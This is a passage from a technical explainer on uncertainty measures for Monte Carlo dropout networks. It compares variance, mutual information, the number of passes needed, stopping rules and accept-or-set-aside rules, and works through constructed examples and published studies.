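Mutual information comes from splitting entropy in the same way as variance. The entropy of the mean prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the passes is the label noise, and the difference, which is the mutual information, is the model uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe it as the information about the weights one would expect to gain from the input's true label. In the opening example, another coin toss would give no information about the network's weights, so the mutual information is 0.

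The table compares the two measures on constructed inputs. The symbol is the unfamiliar one from the first section, for which half the functions return 0.99 and half return 0.01.

| Input | p̄ | s | Total variance | Label noise | s² | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Input A | 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.09 | 0.0886 | 0.0014 | 0.0076 |
| Input B | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0576 | 0.0324 | 0.142 |
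| Symbol | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.2401 | 0.637 |

Replacing the variance with mutual information does not remove the problem of extreme means, because the mean also limits mutual information. Entropy cannot be negative, so, as Smith and Gal note, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the mean prediction. With two classes and a mean of 0.99, that entropy is only 0.056.

Smith and Gal were studying how to detect inputs that someone has altered to fool a network. Earlier work had used the variance of the passes for this, which they considered somewhat ad hoc but fairly effective, and they offered an explanation. If log p is replaced by p − 1, the start of its series expansion, mutual information becomes

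MI ≈ Var(p_1) + … + Var(p_K)

which is the variance averaged over classes, times K. On this account the variance works because it is the leading term of mutual information.

The argument makes it plausible that the sum of the variances and the mutual information rise and fall together, but the sum is a poor estimate of the mutual information. For input B, the sum is 0.065, less than half the mutual information of 0.142. Replacing log p with p − 1 is accurate only for probabilities near 1. At p = 0.1, p − 1 is −0.9, while log p is −2.3, so the error is largest for unlikely classes.

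Toure and Stephens obtain a better approximation by expanding the entropy itself around the mean prediction. The first-order terms average to zero over the passes, because deviations from a mean cancel. The second derivative of the entropy with respect to p_k is −1/p_k, and there are no cross terms between classes. What remains is

MI ≈ ½ [ Var(p_1)/p̄_1 + … + Var(p_K)/p̄_K ]

For input A this gives 0.0078, close to the exact 0.0076. For input B it gives ½ (0.0324/0.90 + 0.0324/0.10) = 0.018 + 0.162 = 0.180, which is about a quarter too high but much closer to the exact value than 0.065. Both classes have the same variance, but the unlikely class contributes nine times as much because its variance is divided by a smaller mean.

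With two classes the formula simplifies to s² / (2p̄(1 − p̄)), which is half the share of the total variance that comes from disagreement. That share is 36% for input B and under 2% for input A. Substituting the approximation for s gives ½ p̄(1 − p̄) times the squared logit spread, whereas s² is approximately [p̄(1 − p̄)]² times the squared logit spread. If the logit spread stays at 1 and the mean prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.99, s² falls by a factor of about 640 and mutual information by a factor of about 25. Mutual information therefore compresses the logit spread less than s² does, but still heavily.

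### The case for variance, class by class

Sale and colleagues argue that the variance is a measure of uncertainty in its own right. They treat a problem with K classes as K separate yes-or-no questions and apply the variance split to each. Each class k then has its own model uncertainty, Var(p_k), and summing over the classes gives an overall figure. The average variance over classes from the previous section is this sum divided by K.

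Their argument rests on axioms, mostly from Wimmer and colleagues, that any reasonable measure of model uncertainty should satisfy. The measure should be zero exactly when all passes agree, and it should grow if the passes move further apart around the same mean. It should stay the same if every pass shifts by the same amount, because the shift changes the estimate but not how precisely the data determine it. The class-by-class variance has all three properties, but mutual information lacks the third.

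Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the failure with passes spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and then between 0.45 and 0.85. They report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 (in bits, from logarithms to base 2). The second figure appears to be an error, because the integral gives 0.043, so the failure is slight in this example. It becomes substantial when the passes are near 0 or 1. Passes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 have an s of 0.05 and mutual information of 0.005, using natural logarithms. Passes that alternate between 0.89 and 0.99 have the same s, but their mutual information is 0.026, five times as much.

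Whether the two inputs show equal disagreement depends on the scale. Their predictions vary equally in probability, but in logits the predictions for the input near the edge vary six times as much. Its chance of error ranges from 1% to 11%, a much larger ratio than the other input's 45% to 55%. Toure and Stephens therefore regard the failed axiom as an advantage, because a measure that ignores where the mean lies cannot correct for the ceiling. Neither side can settle this by proof, since the choice depends on whether the user cares about differences in probability, which favors the axiom, or ratios, which favors violating it.

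A second criticism of mutual information, that it can fall when the passes spread out around the same mean, is wrong. Wimmer and colleagues make this claim, but the distributions in their example have different means, 0.70 and 0.50. An earlier preprint by Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that mutual information never falls in this situation. Toure and Stephens still repeat the claim and count it in favour of their own measure.

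Another of the axioms requires model uncertainty to be greatest when every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. Mutual information and the spread both fail it, because they peak when half the passes return 0 and the other half 1. Wimmer and colleagues consider that a state of some knowledge, since the true probability is then known to be either 0 or 1. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. The same holds for the spread, which is 0.5 in that case and only 0.29 when the passes fall evenly between 0 and 1. So even a fairly large spread may understate how much the data leave unresolved.

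In practice, the choice between variance and mutual information often makes little difference. Sale and colleagues used five separately trained networks to test how well each measure detects images from an unfamiliar dataset. The score was the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, the score was 0.882 for variance and 0.895 for mutual information when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, and 0.959 and 0.969 when they were Japanese characters. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.761 and 0.760.

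The more practical benefit is that uncertainty is measured separately for each class. In one scan of a cancer patient, Sale and colleagues found negligible model uncertainty about melanoma but a great deal about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could respond by having experts label more scans of those two diseases, which a single overall figure would not have identified. This is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the extra labels would have helped. The method in the 2023 preprint also lets users weight each class's variance, so that uncertainty about a dangerous class counts for more.

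### Correcting for rare classes

Attaching a variance to each class brings the ceiling back in a more troublesome form, because dangerous classes are often rare. If a class has a mean prediction of 0.01, its variance cannot exceed about 0.01 even when the passes disagree as much as possible. Toure and Stephens therefore take the terms of their approximation to mutual information one class at a time:

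C_k = Var(p_k) / (2p̄_k)

The maximum of C_k is ½(1 − p̄_k). As a class's mean prediction p̄_k approaches 0, this maximum approaches one half, while the maximum of the variance approaches zero. In a hypothetical prediction, a class with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same C_k, 0.0025, as a class with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The correction works only for low mean predictions, because C_k still goes to zero as the mean approaches 1. A user who wants to detect doubt about a prediction of 0.99 has to look at the C_k of the classes the network did not choose.

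The approximation is weakest for the same rare classes, since dividing by a small mean also magnifies the terms that the expansion leaves out. Toure and Stephens supply a check based on the third central moment m_3, the average of the cubed deviations from the mean, which is large when the passes lean to one side:

ρ_k = |m_3| / (3 p̄_k Var(p_k))

As a rule of thumb, they treat C_k as unreliable when ρ_k exceeds 0.3. ρ_k is 0.09 for the unlikely class of input A and 0.90 for the unlikely class of input B, where two of the ten passes are far from the rest. The higher value is consistent with the larger error found above.

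Their main test used 39,970 photographs of the retina, sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of which are serious enough to require treatment. For each measure, they set aside the most uncertain images first and recorded the share of accepted serious cases that the network had labelled as not needing treatment. The table gives this share averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. One network had random Gaussian weights throughout, the other had dropout only before its last layer, and both made 30 passes per image.

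| Measure used to set images aside | Gaussian weights | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Higher C_k of the two serious grades | 0.285 | 0.419 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| Variance summed over all four grades | 0.457 | 0.364 |
| Higher variance of the two serious grades | 0.606 | 0.424 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 0.604 | 0.249 |
| 1 minus the highest mean prediction | 0.639 | 0.268 |

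With Gaussian weights, the results fit the theory well. The most serious grade had a mean prediction of about 0.06, so its raw variance could vary only slightly, and dividing by the mean more than halved the share of missed cases. But the gain may come more from asking a yes-or-no question than from dividing by the mean. Toure and Stephens mention in a footnote that exact mutual information did equally well, at 0.284, once they merged the four grades into "needs treatment" and "does not". They left it out of the main comparison partly because the calculation broke down at means near 0 or 1. The advantage is also limited to missed serious cases. For errors of any kind, the highest mean prediction was slightly better than C_k, with an average of 0.126 against 0.143.

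With Monte Carlo dropout the order reversed, and the two measures that do not use disagreement between passes beat every variance in the table. Toure and Stephens attribute this to lopsided passes, which make C_k unreliable for the serious grades. That can explain only part of the reversal, because exact mutual information does not depend on the expansion and still did no better than C_k. A more elaborate score did best, at 0.197. It combines the C_k of a serious grade and a harmless one, but only if the probability of one tends to rise across passes when the other falls. So with dropout it still helped to know which classes the passes disagreed about, even though the size of the disagreement alone was a worse guide than the mean prediction.

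## How many passes are needed

The spread computed from T passes estimates the true spread, which is the standard deviation over every pass the network could make. Another T passes on the same input would draw different masks and give a somewhat different estimate. With too few passes, the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

### The sampling error of the spread

Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give a formula for the error. Let σ be the true spread and μ_4 the average fourth power of the deviations from the true mean. The estimated variance s², with divisor T − 1, then has a sampling variance of

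Var(s²) = (1/T) [ μ_4 − σ⁴ (T − 3)/(T − 1) ]

For outputs that follow a bell curve, μ_4 is 3σ⁴ and the right side simplifies to 2σ⁴/(T − 1). The relative error of s² is therefore √(2/(T − 1)). Taking a square root roughly halves a small relative error, so the relative error of s is about

1 / √(2(T − 1))

If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of their estimated standard deviation is about 24% for 10 passes, 13% for 30 and 7% for 100. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. The relative error of the mean prediction is usually much smaller. Its standard error is σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and T is the number of passes. If σ is 0.09, the standard error is 0.016 after 30 passes.

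The table applies this to two made-up borderline inputs with true spreads of 0.09 and 0.11. With a threshold of 0.10, the user should accept the first and set the second aside.

| Passes | Relative error of s | Chance of setting aside the input with σ = 0.09 | Chance of accepting the input with σ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| 30 | 13% | 18% | 27% |
| 100 | 7% | 6% | 11% |
| 200 | 5% | 1% | 4% |

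These probabilities are exact if the outputs are normally distributed. A quicker calculation, which treats s as normally distributed too, gives 32%, 20% and 6% for the first input at 10, 30 and 100 passes. Its results are slightly too high at small T because s is skewed and, with 10 passes, falls below the true spread 56% of the time. The skew also makes wrong acceptances more common than wrong rejections in the table, and wrong acceptances are usually more harmful.

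The number of passes needed grows as the true spread approaches the threshold. About 220 passes reduce the chance of a wrong decision to 1% when the true spread is 0.09, but a true spread of 0.099 would need about 26,500. More passes narrow the range around the threshold where the decision depends on chance, but no number of passes eliminates it.

### Why skewed outputs do worse

Bell-shaped outputs are a favourable case, but confident predictions rarely have them. The sigmoid compresses differences near 1, so most passes give nearly the same output and a few give much lower ones.

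Input B from the earlier examples is an extreme version. Suppose its ten passes reflect the network's overall behavior on it, with 80% of all passes giving 0.99 and 20% giving 0.54. Its μ_4 is 3.25σ⁴, so the formula gives a relative error of 25% at 10 passes, only slightly worse than for a bell curve. But the formula describes only the typical size of the error. There is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that all ten passes give 0.99. The estimated spread is then 0, and the user accepts a prediction whose true spread is 0.18. With bell-shaped outputs and the same true spread, s would fall below 0.10 only 3% of the time. Thirty passes reduce the chance of accepting B to 1%.

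The relative error is much larger when doubtful passes are rarer. If only one pass in twenty gave 0.54, μ_4 would be 18σ⁴ and the relative error at 30 passes would be 38%, almost three times the bell-curve figure. There would also be a 21% chance that none of the 30 passes was doubtful. In general, even if 30 passes all agree, the true rate of disagreeing passes could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

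### Numbers of passes in practice

Most published studies use far fewer passes than these calculations suggest for a borderline input. Toure and Stephens used 30 for their retina photographs, and Leibig and colleagues used 100. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a regression study, used 50 per test case.

Some researchers chose the number of passes by experiment. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, used a dropout network to predict the grade and genetic features of brain tumours from MRI scans. They tried 10 to 100 passes, found that the average uncertainty levelled off at about 20 to 30, and chose 30. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which estimates the relative position and orientation of sensors, used 25 passes. Most of the improvement in its uncertainty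 intervals came between 5 and 25 passes.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods on artificial two-class data, using 200 passes for the dropout network. They report that using 50 or 500 passes instead had "no significant effect" on the results. By the formula above, the relative error of s is 10% at 50 passes and 3% at 500, so individual spreads must have become more precise even though the results did not change significantly.

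### Stable averages and unstable decisions

This is because these studies judge the number of passes by averages over many inputs, in which individual errors largely cancel. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues had 236 test patients. If the patients' spreads were of similar size and each had an independent error of 24% after ten passes, the average spread would have an error of only about 1.5%. The average would therefore look stable even though each patient's spread was still imprecise.

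An average can still reveal a systematic error. For example, dividing by T instead of T − 1 makes s² too low on average, by 10% at 10 passes and 3% at 30. Mutual information, which the tumour study used to measure model uncertainty, has roughly the same bias. The levelling off at 20 to 30 passes may therefore mostly reflect this bias becoming too small to notice.

The same is true of accept-or-refer decisions. In a constructed set of 1,000 inputs, 100 have a true spread of 0.09, 100 have 0.11, and the rest are far from the threshold of 0.10. With 30 passes, the user wrongly refers about 18 of the first hundred and wrongly accepts about 27 of the second. These 45 chance errors raise coverage by only 9 inputs in 1,000, and a second run would give almost the same coverage with a different set of errors. For an input with a true spread of 0.09, two runs of 30 passes would lead to opposite decisions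 29% of the time. Fixing the random seed would make the decisions repeatable but no more accurate.

*Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) shows the same contrast in the selection of images for labelling. Its network detects broccoli heads and classifies their defects, and in each round it selected the 200 images it was least certain about. In a preliminary test, the certainty values for an image were less consistent with 20 passes than with 40. Yet the accuracy of the retrained network differed by at most 1.7 points out of 100 between the two settings over thirteen rounds, and in the three rounds with a statistically significant difference, 20 passes did better. Such noise matters little when the aim is to select a useful batch of images, but it could change the decision for a patient whose scan is near the threshold.

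### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed number of passes, T, uses as many passes on an easy input as on a difficult one. Checking after every pass and stopping once the answer is clear would avoid this, but ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under repeated checking. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one number of passes fixed in advance. Repeated checks give it more chances to miss, and sampling may stop when it does.

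Denoodt and Hess solve this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of regions C_1, C_2, …, one after each pass, that satisfies

P( μ is in C_t for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − α

where μ is the list of mean class probabilities that infinitely many passes would give. Because the guarantee covers all t at once, the user may stop at any time and for any reason. The construction resembles betting. For each candidate value of a class's mean, the method tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the candidate is correct, the capital is unlikely ever to grow large, so a large capital rules the candidate out. The values that remain form an interval from L_c to U_c for each class c. Denoodt and Hess tighten the intervals further by keeping only values that every earlier interval also allowed, and by using the fact that the class probabilities sum to 1.

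They propose three stopping rules, each for a different use of the prediction:

1. To choose a class, stop when the lower bound of the leading class exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.
2. To estimate all the class probabilities, stop when every bound is within a chosen distance ε of the current estimate.
3. To decide whether any class has a mean probability of at least q, stop when some lower bound reaches q or all the upper bounds are below it.

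For example, if "cat" has an interval of 0.55 to 0.80 and "dog" has one of 0.15 to 0.40, the first rule stops and returns "cat". The second rule would continue if ε were 0.05. With probability at least 1 − α, the answer a rule returns is the one that infinitely many passes would give, though that answer can still be wrong about the image.

Denoodt and Hess tested only the first rule, with α = 0.05. They simulated 500 three-class inputs. In the 65% that were easy, the leading class had a mean of 0.75. In the rest, the top two classes were nearly tied, with means of 0.46 and 0.44. The rule found the true leading class every time, though about a fifth of the inputs were still unresolved at the limit of 400 passes.

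The more realistic test used 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and the ResNet-18 with a Laplace approximation described earlier. The limit was 200 passes, and a separate run of 1,000 passes provided the reference answer for each image. Because checking the intervals takes time, they were checked at only eight points, the first after 16 passes.

| Method | Average passes | Agreement with the reference | Seconds per image |
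|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 |
| Fixed | 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 |
| Fixed | 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 |
| Adaptive | 48.6 | 99.8% | 0.253 |

The smallest fixed number that matched the adaptive rule's agreement was 136, and the adaptive rule was 2.24 times faster, even though the interval calculations took about a fifth of its time. It reached a decision on 89.9% of the images, and all of those decisions agreed with the reference. The other tenth ran to the limit and used about 40% of all the passes. Half the images needed no more than 24. (The paper also gives an upper quartile of 183 passes, which can't be right. If a quarter of the images needed 183 or more and the rest needed the minimum of 16, the average would already be 58.)

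The time saved by stopping early depends on the hardware. If a processor can run 136 passes as one batch, stopping after 16 would save computation but little time.

All three guarantees concern the mean, which is the same for inputs A and B. This is the main limitation for someone who accepts predictions by their spread. If the rule stops after 16 passes on an image, the estimated spread has a relative error of 18%, even if the outputs are bell-shaped. The estimate will probably also be too low on average, because the intervals narrow faster when the passes happen to agree, so the rule tends to stop at those moments.

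### Stopping when the spread has settled

*Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) describes an earlier stopping rule based on the variance. The rule recomputes each class's variance after every dropout pass and stops once the change from the previous value has stayed within a tolerance δ for all classes over P passes in a row. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.0005, P = 10 and a limit of 1,000 passes, the rule used 500 passes on average and cut the time per image from 35.5 to 18.0 seconds.

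The number of passes depends heavily on the two settings, P and δ. With P = 10, it averaged 13 for δ = 0.1, 142 for δ = 0.001 and 812 for δ = 0.0001. The method provides no way to tell which δ is small enough, and Denoodt and Hess object that it gives no statistical guarantee or indication of the result's accuracy.

The objection is sound, because small changes do not imply a small error. One new pass changes an average over T passes by roughly 1/T, while the error of the average shrinks only as 1/√T. After 100 passes on an input with bell-shaped predictions, the typical change in the variance is about a tenth of the remaining error. Bethell and colleagues sketch a proof that the rule will stop once the variance is close to its true value, but the user needs to know that the variance is close once the rule has stopped. Input B is a counterexample. With probability 0.8^11, or 9%, its first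 eleven passes all give 0.99. The variance then stays at 0 for ten comparisons in a row, so the rule with P = 10 stops, however small δ is, and the passes appear to agree perfectly.

A guarantee for the spread itself is possible, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved that for a number of draws fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ (here a chance of error, not a tolerance),

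σ ≤ s + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (T − 1) )

whatever the shape of the distribution. The price of that generality is high. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.25 after 100 passes, and a user who measures a spread of 0.05 needs about 2,400 passes to be sure that the true value is below 0.10.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, derive much tighter bounds, including confidence sequences for the standard deviation. A user could therefore stop as soon as the whole interval for σ lies on one side of θ, a version of Denoodt and Hess's third rule for the spread. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas compare their bounds with an ideal bound that assumes the true mean and the variability of the squared deviations are known. For bell-shaped outputs, that ideal bound would need about 150 passes in the example above. A real interval has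 to estimate both quantities and would need more, so a guaranteed decision about the spread still takes many passes even when the input's spread is far from the threshold.

*Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) avoids sampling by carrying a mean and a variance through the layers in a single pass. In regression tests, the results closely matched the mean and variance from 10,000 dropout passes. The method has no sampling error, so a borderline input gets the same decision every time, but the approximation can introduce other errors. The extension to convolutional networks, which most image classifiers use, was still in progress at the time.

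## Rules that combine the spread with the mean

A rule that limits only the spread accepts every prediction on which the passes agree, even one that gives two classes equal probability, however many passes a user makes. Many rules therefore also use the mean prediction. For example, suppose the two-class network used for inputs A and B is given a third constructed input, C, and its passes alternate between 0.53 and 0.57. The mean prediction is 0.55 and the spread is 0.02, so the passes agree closely but barely favour one class.

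| Rule | A (p̄ 0.90, s 0.037) | B (p̄ 0.90, s 0.18) | C (p̄ 0.55, s 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0.10 | accept | set aside | accept |
| p̄ at least 0.85 | accept | accept | set aside |
| Both limits | accept | set aside | set aside |
| p̄ − 2s at least 0.7 | accept (0.83) | set aside (0.54) | set aside (0.51) |
| Ratio p̄/s | 24 | 5 | 27.5 |

Separate limits on the mean and the spread give the same answers here as the lower bound p̄ − 2s, but the two rules can disagree. An input with a mean of 0.75 and a spread of 0.02 fails the mean limit, yet its lower bound of 0.71 is high enough. An input with a mean of 0.86 and a spread of 0.09 meets both separate limits, but its lower bound of 0.68 is too low. Both rules accept any input with a mean of 0.99 or more, however its passes vary, because the ceiling on s is so low at those means.

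The factor of 2 in the lower bound comes from the bell curve, where about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. With other distributions, up to 20% of passes can lie at or below the bound. Input B reaches that maximum, since two of its ten passes are exactly at its bound of 0.54. The bound describes where the passes fall, so a lower bound of 0.83 doesn't mean that at least 83% of such predictions are right.

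### Selecting machine-made training labels

The best-known rule with two limits comes from self-training, a way of using unlabelled data. Developers train a network on a small labelled set, use it to predict labels for a large unlabelled set, and train a new network on both. Many of the predicted labels, or pseudo-labels, are wrong, and the new network learns the mistakes. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, therefore kept only the labels that met these conditions:

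- A positive label ("this is a cat") needs a probability of at least 0.7 and a spread of at most 0.05.
- A negative label ("this is not a cat") needs a probability of at most 0.05 and a spread of at most 0.005.

An image with no acceptable positive label can still contribute negative labels. The limit on the spread has to be much smaller for negative labels than for positive ones because probabilities near 0 vary less. At a probability of 0.05, a logit spread of about 0.1 reaches the limit for negative labels.

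Rizve and colleagues computed the spread from 10 dropout passes and chose the limits on 1,000 validation images from CIFAR-10. On those images, the positive limits selected 531 labels, of which 92.28% were correct. They used the same limits for CIFAR-100 and for a collection of videos. For photographs that can contain several kinds of object, they lowered the probability limit to 0.5.

In the first round on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled images, 72.03% of all predicted labels were correct. A probability limit alone raised this to 77.44%, and adding the spread limit raised it to 94.87%. The final network's error rate was 8.14% with the spread limit and 16.50% without it. The table shows the share of correct labels in the first round on CIFAR-100, with 4,000 labelled images.

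| Selection rule | Probability limit 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 54.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Probability only, calibrated with Monte Carlo dropout | 64.8% | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| Probability and spread | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

These comparisons probably overstate what the spread contributes, because they don't hold the number of selected labels fixed. Adding a second limit leaves fewer labels, and a stricter selection tends to be more accurate whatever the criterion. In the first two rows, accuracy rises steadily with the probability limit. Rizve and colleagues concede that a higher limit on the probability alone might work equally well, but argue that it would be hard to find and would not carry over to other datasets.

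The bottom row supports the suspicion. Once the spread limit is in place, raising the probability limit from 0.7 to 0.9 changes almost nothing, presumably because most of the remaining labels already have probabilities above 0.9. For example, if the logit spread is 1, a probability spread below 0.05 requires a probability of at least about 0.95. The spread limit therefore acts partly as a hidden, stricter limit on the probability. It sometimes does more, since Rizve and colleagues show wrong labels with probabilities above 0.9 that it removed, but they do not say how common these were.

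Disagreement between predictions was also useful when it came from random changes to the images rather than to the weights. When Rizve and colleagues replaced dropout with random cropping and flipping, the final error rate was 8.28%, almost the same as with dropout.

*Improving Pseudo-labelling and Enhancing Robustness for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (Khan, Shaaban and Khan, 2024) adapted the rule for networks that must work on a new kind of image, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. It kept the probability limit but replaced the spread limit with a minimum on a certainty score, defined as 1 − tanh(variance) and again computed from 10 passes. Averaged over four kinds of image, the share of correct labels rose from 85.34% to 92.20%.

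The printed formula can't explain this gain. The variance of a probability is at most about 0.25, so the certainty score stays above 0.7. Khan and colleagues chose limits of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 for their four datasets, none of which would reject any labels. Even with the standard deviation in place of the variance, the first three would have no effect. Yet in one set of runs, test accuracy on the dataset with sketches fell from 77.6% to 58.4% as the limit rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Either their program computes something other than the printed formula, or results vary greatly between training runs.

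### Dividing the score by the spread

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*, used a ratio to decide which medical predictions to accept. HER2 is a protein whose level in a breast tumour helps doctors choose the treatment. Pathologists grade stained tissue as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, and Shen and colleagues trained five networks to predict the grade from images taken by a cheap device without lenses. Their measure of certainty was

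ordinary score / spread

with the spread computed from 256 passes at a dropout rate of 70%. They accepted a prediction if the ratio exceeded a limit for the predicted grade: 12.1 for grade 0, 16.2 for 1+, 11.6 for 2+ and 21.2 for 3+. With an ordinary score of 0.95, a prediction of 3+ therefore needs a spread below 0.045, while a prediction of 2+ needs one below 0.082.

The networks graded 80.8% of the 412 tissue samples in the test set correctly. The rule set aside 24 of the 79 wrong predictions (30.4%) and 24 of the 333 right ones (7.2%). This left 364 accepted predictions, a coverage of 88%, of which 55 were wrong and 84.9% were right. Looser limits set aside 20.2% of the wrong predictions and 3.6% of the right ones, giving a coverage of 93% and an accuracy of 83.6%.

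The rule clearly did better than setting samples aside at random, but Shen and colleagues don't compare it with a limit on the ordinary score alone. The spread may therefore contribute little to the improvement. Many of the remaining errors may also reflect label noise, which can be present even when the spread is small. Three pathologists agreed on the exact grade in only 75.9% of cases and 68.9% of the 2+ cases.

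At dropout rates below 70%, the rule caught fewer wrong predictions, and at rates of 95% or more, it set aside many more right ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that too little randomness understates the uncertainty. But a lower dropout rate also shrinks the spreads and raises the ratios, so if the limits stayed the same, the rule would have accepted more predictions, both right and wrong.

A more basic flaw is that the ratio ranks inputs mostly by their spread. The highest of four class probabilities is always between 0.25 and 1, so it can differ between inputs by a factor of four at most, while spreads can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Input C's ratio of 27.5 is higher than A's 24 and would pass even the strictest of the four limits, although C's predicted class is barely more likely than the alternative. The coin toss, with a spread of 0, has an infinite ratio.

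With two classes, using the mean's distance from 0.5, where the classes tie, helps somewhat. The ratio (p̄ − 0.5)/s is 10.7 for A, 2.2 for B and 2.5 for C, so A ranks well ahead. But if C's spread were 0.002, its ratio would be 25 and C would rank first again. A user of either ratio still needs a separate limit on the mean.

### Whether the spread adds anything once the mean is known

A user who accepts A and sets B aside assumes that B is more likely to be wrong. According to Bayesian decision theory, it isn't. Suppose an accepted prediction costs 1 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, and setting an input aside costs ε. If the weights drawn in pass t were the correct ones, the predicted class would be wrong with probability 1 − p_t. Nobody knows which weights are correct, so the expected error is the average over the passes:

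average of (1 − p_t) = 1 − p̄

The expected error is lowest for the class with the highest mean prediction, where it equals 1 − max p̄. The best rule accepts the prediction if 1 − max p̄ is at most ε, and doesn't use the spread. For input B, the expected error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.10, the same as for A. With ε = 0.15, the user should accept every prediction with a mean of at least 0.85, including the one for B.

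Adding a spread limit can even make results worse by this standard. If a user replaces B with an input that has a mean of 0.87 and a tiny spread, coverage stays the same, but the new input's expected error is 13%, compared with 10% for B.

This argument belongs to a general theory in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), which defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The right measure therefore depends on the user's loss function. It is the variance of the outcome for squared error, entropy for log loss, and 1 − max p̄ for a loss that counts only wrong classes.

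Bickford Smith and colleagues also note that an action can be optimal given someone's beliefs even if those beliefs match reality poorly. This matters for real networks because 1 − p̄ is the expected error only if the passes come from the correct posterior of a suitable model, and dropout masks give at best a rough approximation to that posterior. If the approximation distorts the mean more on some inputs than on others, the spread may help to identify the inputs where the distortion is larger.

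A constructed example shows how this could happen. Two inputs both have a mean prediction of 0.90, but their logits have standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.5 over the passes. Suppose the approximation is too narrow, and the true posterior has the same mean logits but twice the standard deviations. The formula of Kristiadi and colleagues from the first section then gives correct mean predictions of about 0.88 and 0.80. The input with the larger spread is riskier, so a rule that uses both the mean and the spread can beat one that uses only the mean.

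If the approximation is too wide, however, the conclusion reverses. Halving the standard deviations gives correct means of 0.90 and 0.94, which makes the input with the larger spread the safer one. An approximate posterior therefore doesn't by itself justify a spread limit. Rizve and colleagues defend their limit empirically, because probabilities were better calibrated among pseudo-labels with smaller spreads. This finding may not generalise, since in the retina study by Toure and Stephens the variance beat the highest mean prediction only with Gaussian weights, not with dropout.

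### Abstaining where data are lacking

A user may also want to set an input aside only if the training data are insufficient for it, rather than to minimize errors. Franc and Paplham (2025) propose a rule for this in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*. They measure insufficiency by regret, which is the loss from the network's prediction minus the loss from the best prediction possible if the correct weights were known. The rule accepts a prediction if its expected regret is at most a chosen penalty δ. They prove that this rule is optimal when the penalty is the regret for each accepted prediction and δ for each one set aside.

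The coin toss has zero regret, because even someone who knew the correct weights couldn't predict it better. The rule therefore accepts it, which is correct on this view. Accepting it makes sense if the case would otherwise be referred to someone who has the same photograph and no better way of predicting the toss, but it makes little sense if a further test could settle the matter or if the user can't tolerate being wrong half the time.

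The formula for the expected regret depends on the loss. For the squared error of the stated probability it is s², and for the log loss it is the mutual information. If only the predicted class matters, it is

average of (max p_t) − max p̄

where max p_t is the highest class probability in pass t. The table compares these quantities for the three constructed inputs and for the unfamiliar symbol from the first section.

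| Input | Expected error | Regret if only the class matters | Regret for the stated probability (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0324 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Symbol | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.2401 |

B's regret in the middle column is zero because all its passes predict the same class, so finding out which pass is right would not change the prediction. A user who needs only a class has no reason to treat B differently from A, whether the aim is to limit errors or regret. The spread matters when the user needs the probability itself, for example when a doctor will weigh it against the risks of a treatment.

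Franc and Paplham tested their rule on artificial regression problems in which the posterior can be calculated exactly. Over 3,000 trials for each size of training set, it had lower regret than rules based on total uncertainty or on noise alone. With few training examples, the rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because lack of data then accounted for most of the uncertainty. The experiment confirms the theory in a case where its assumptions hold, but it did not test approximate posteriors in neural networks.

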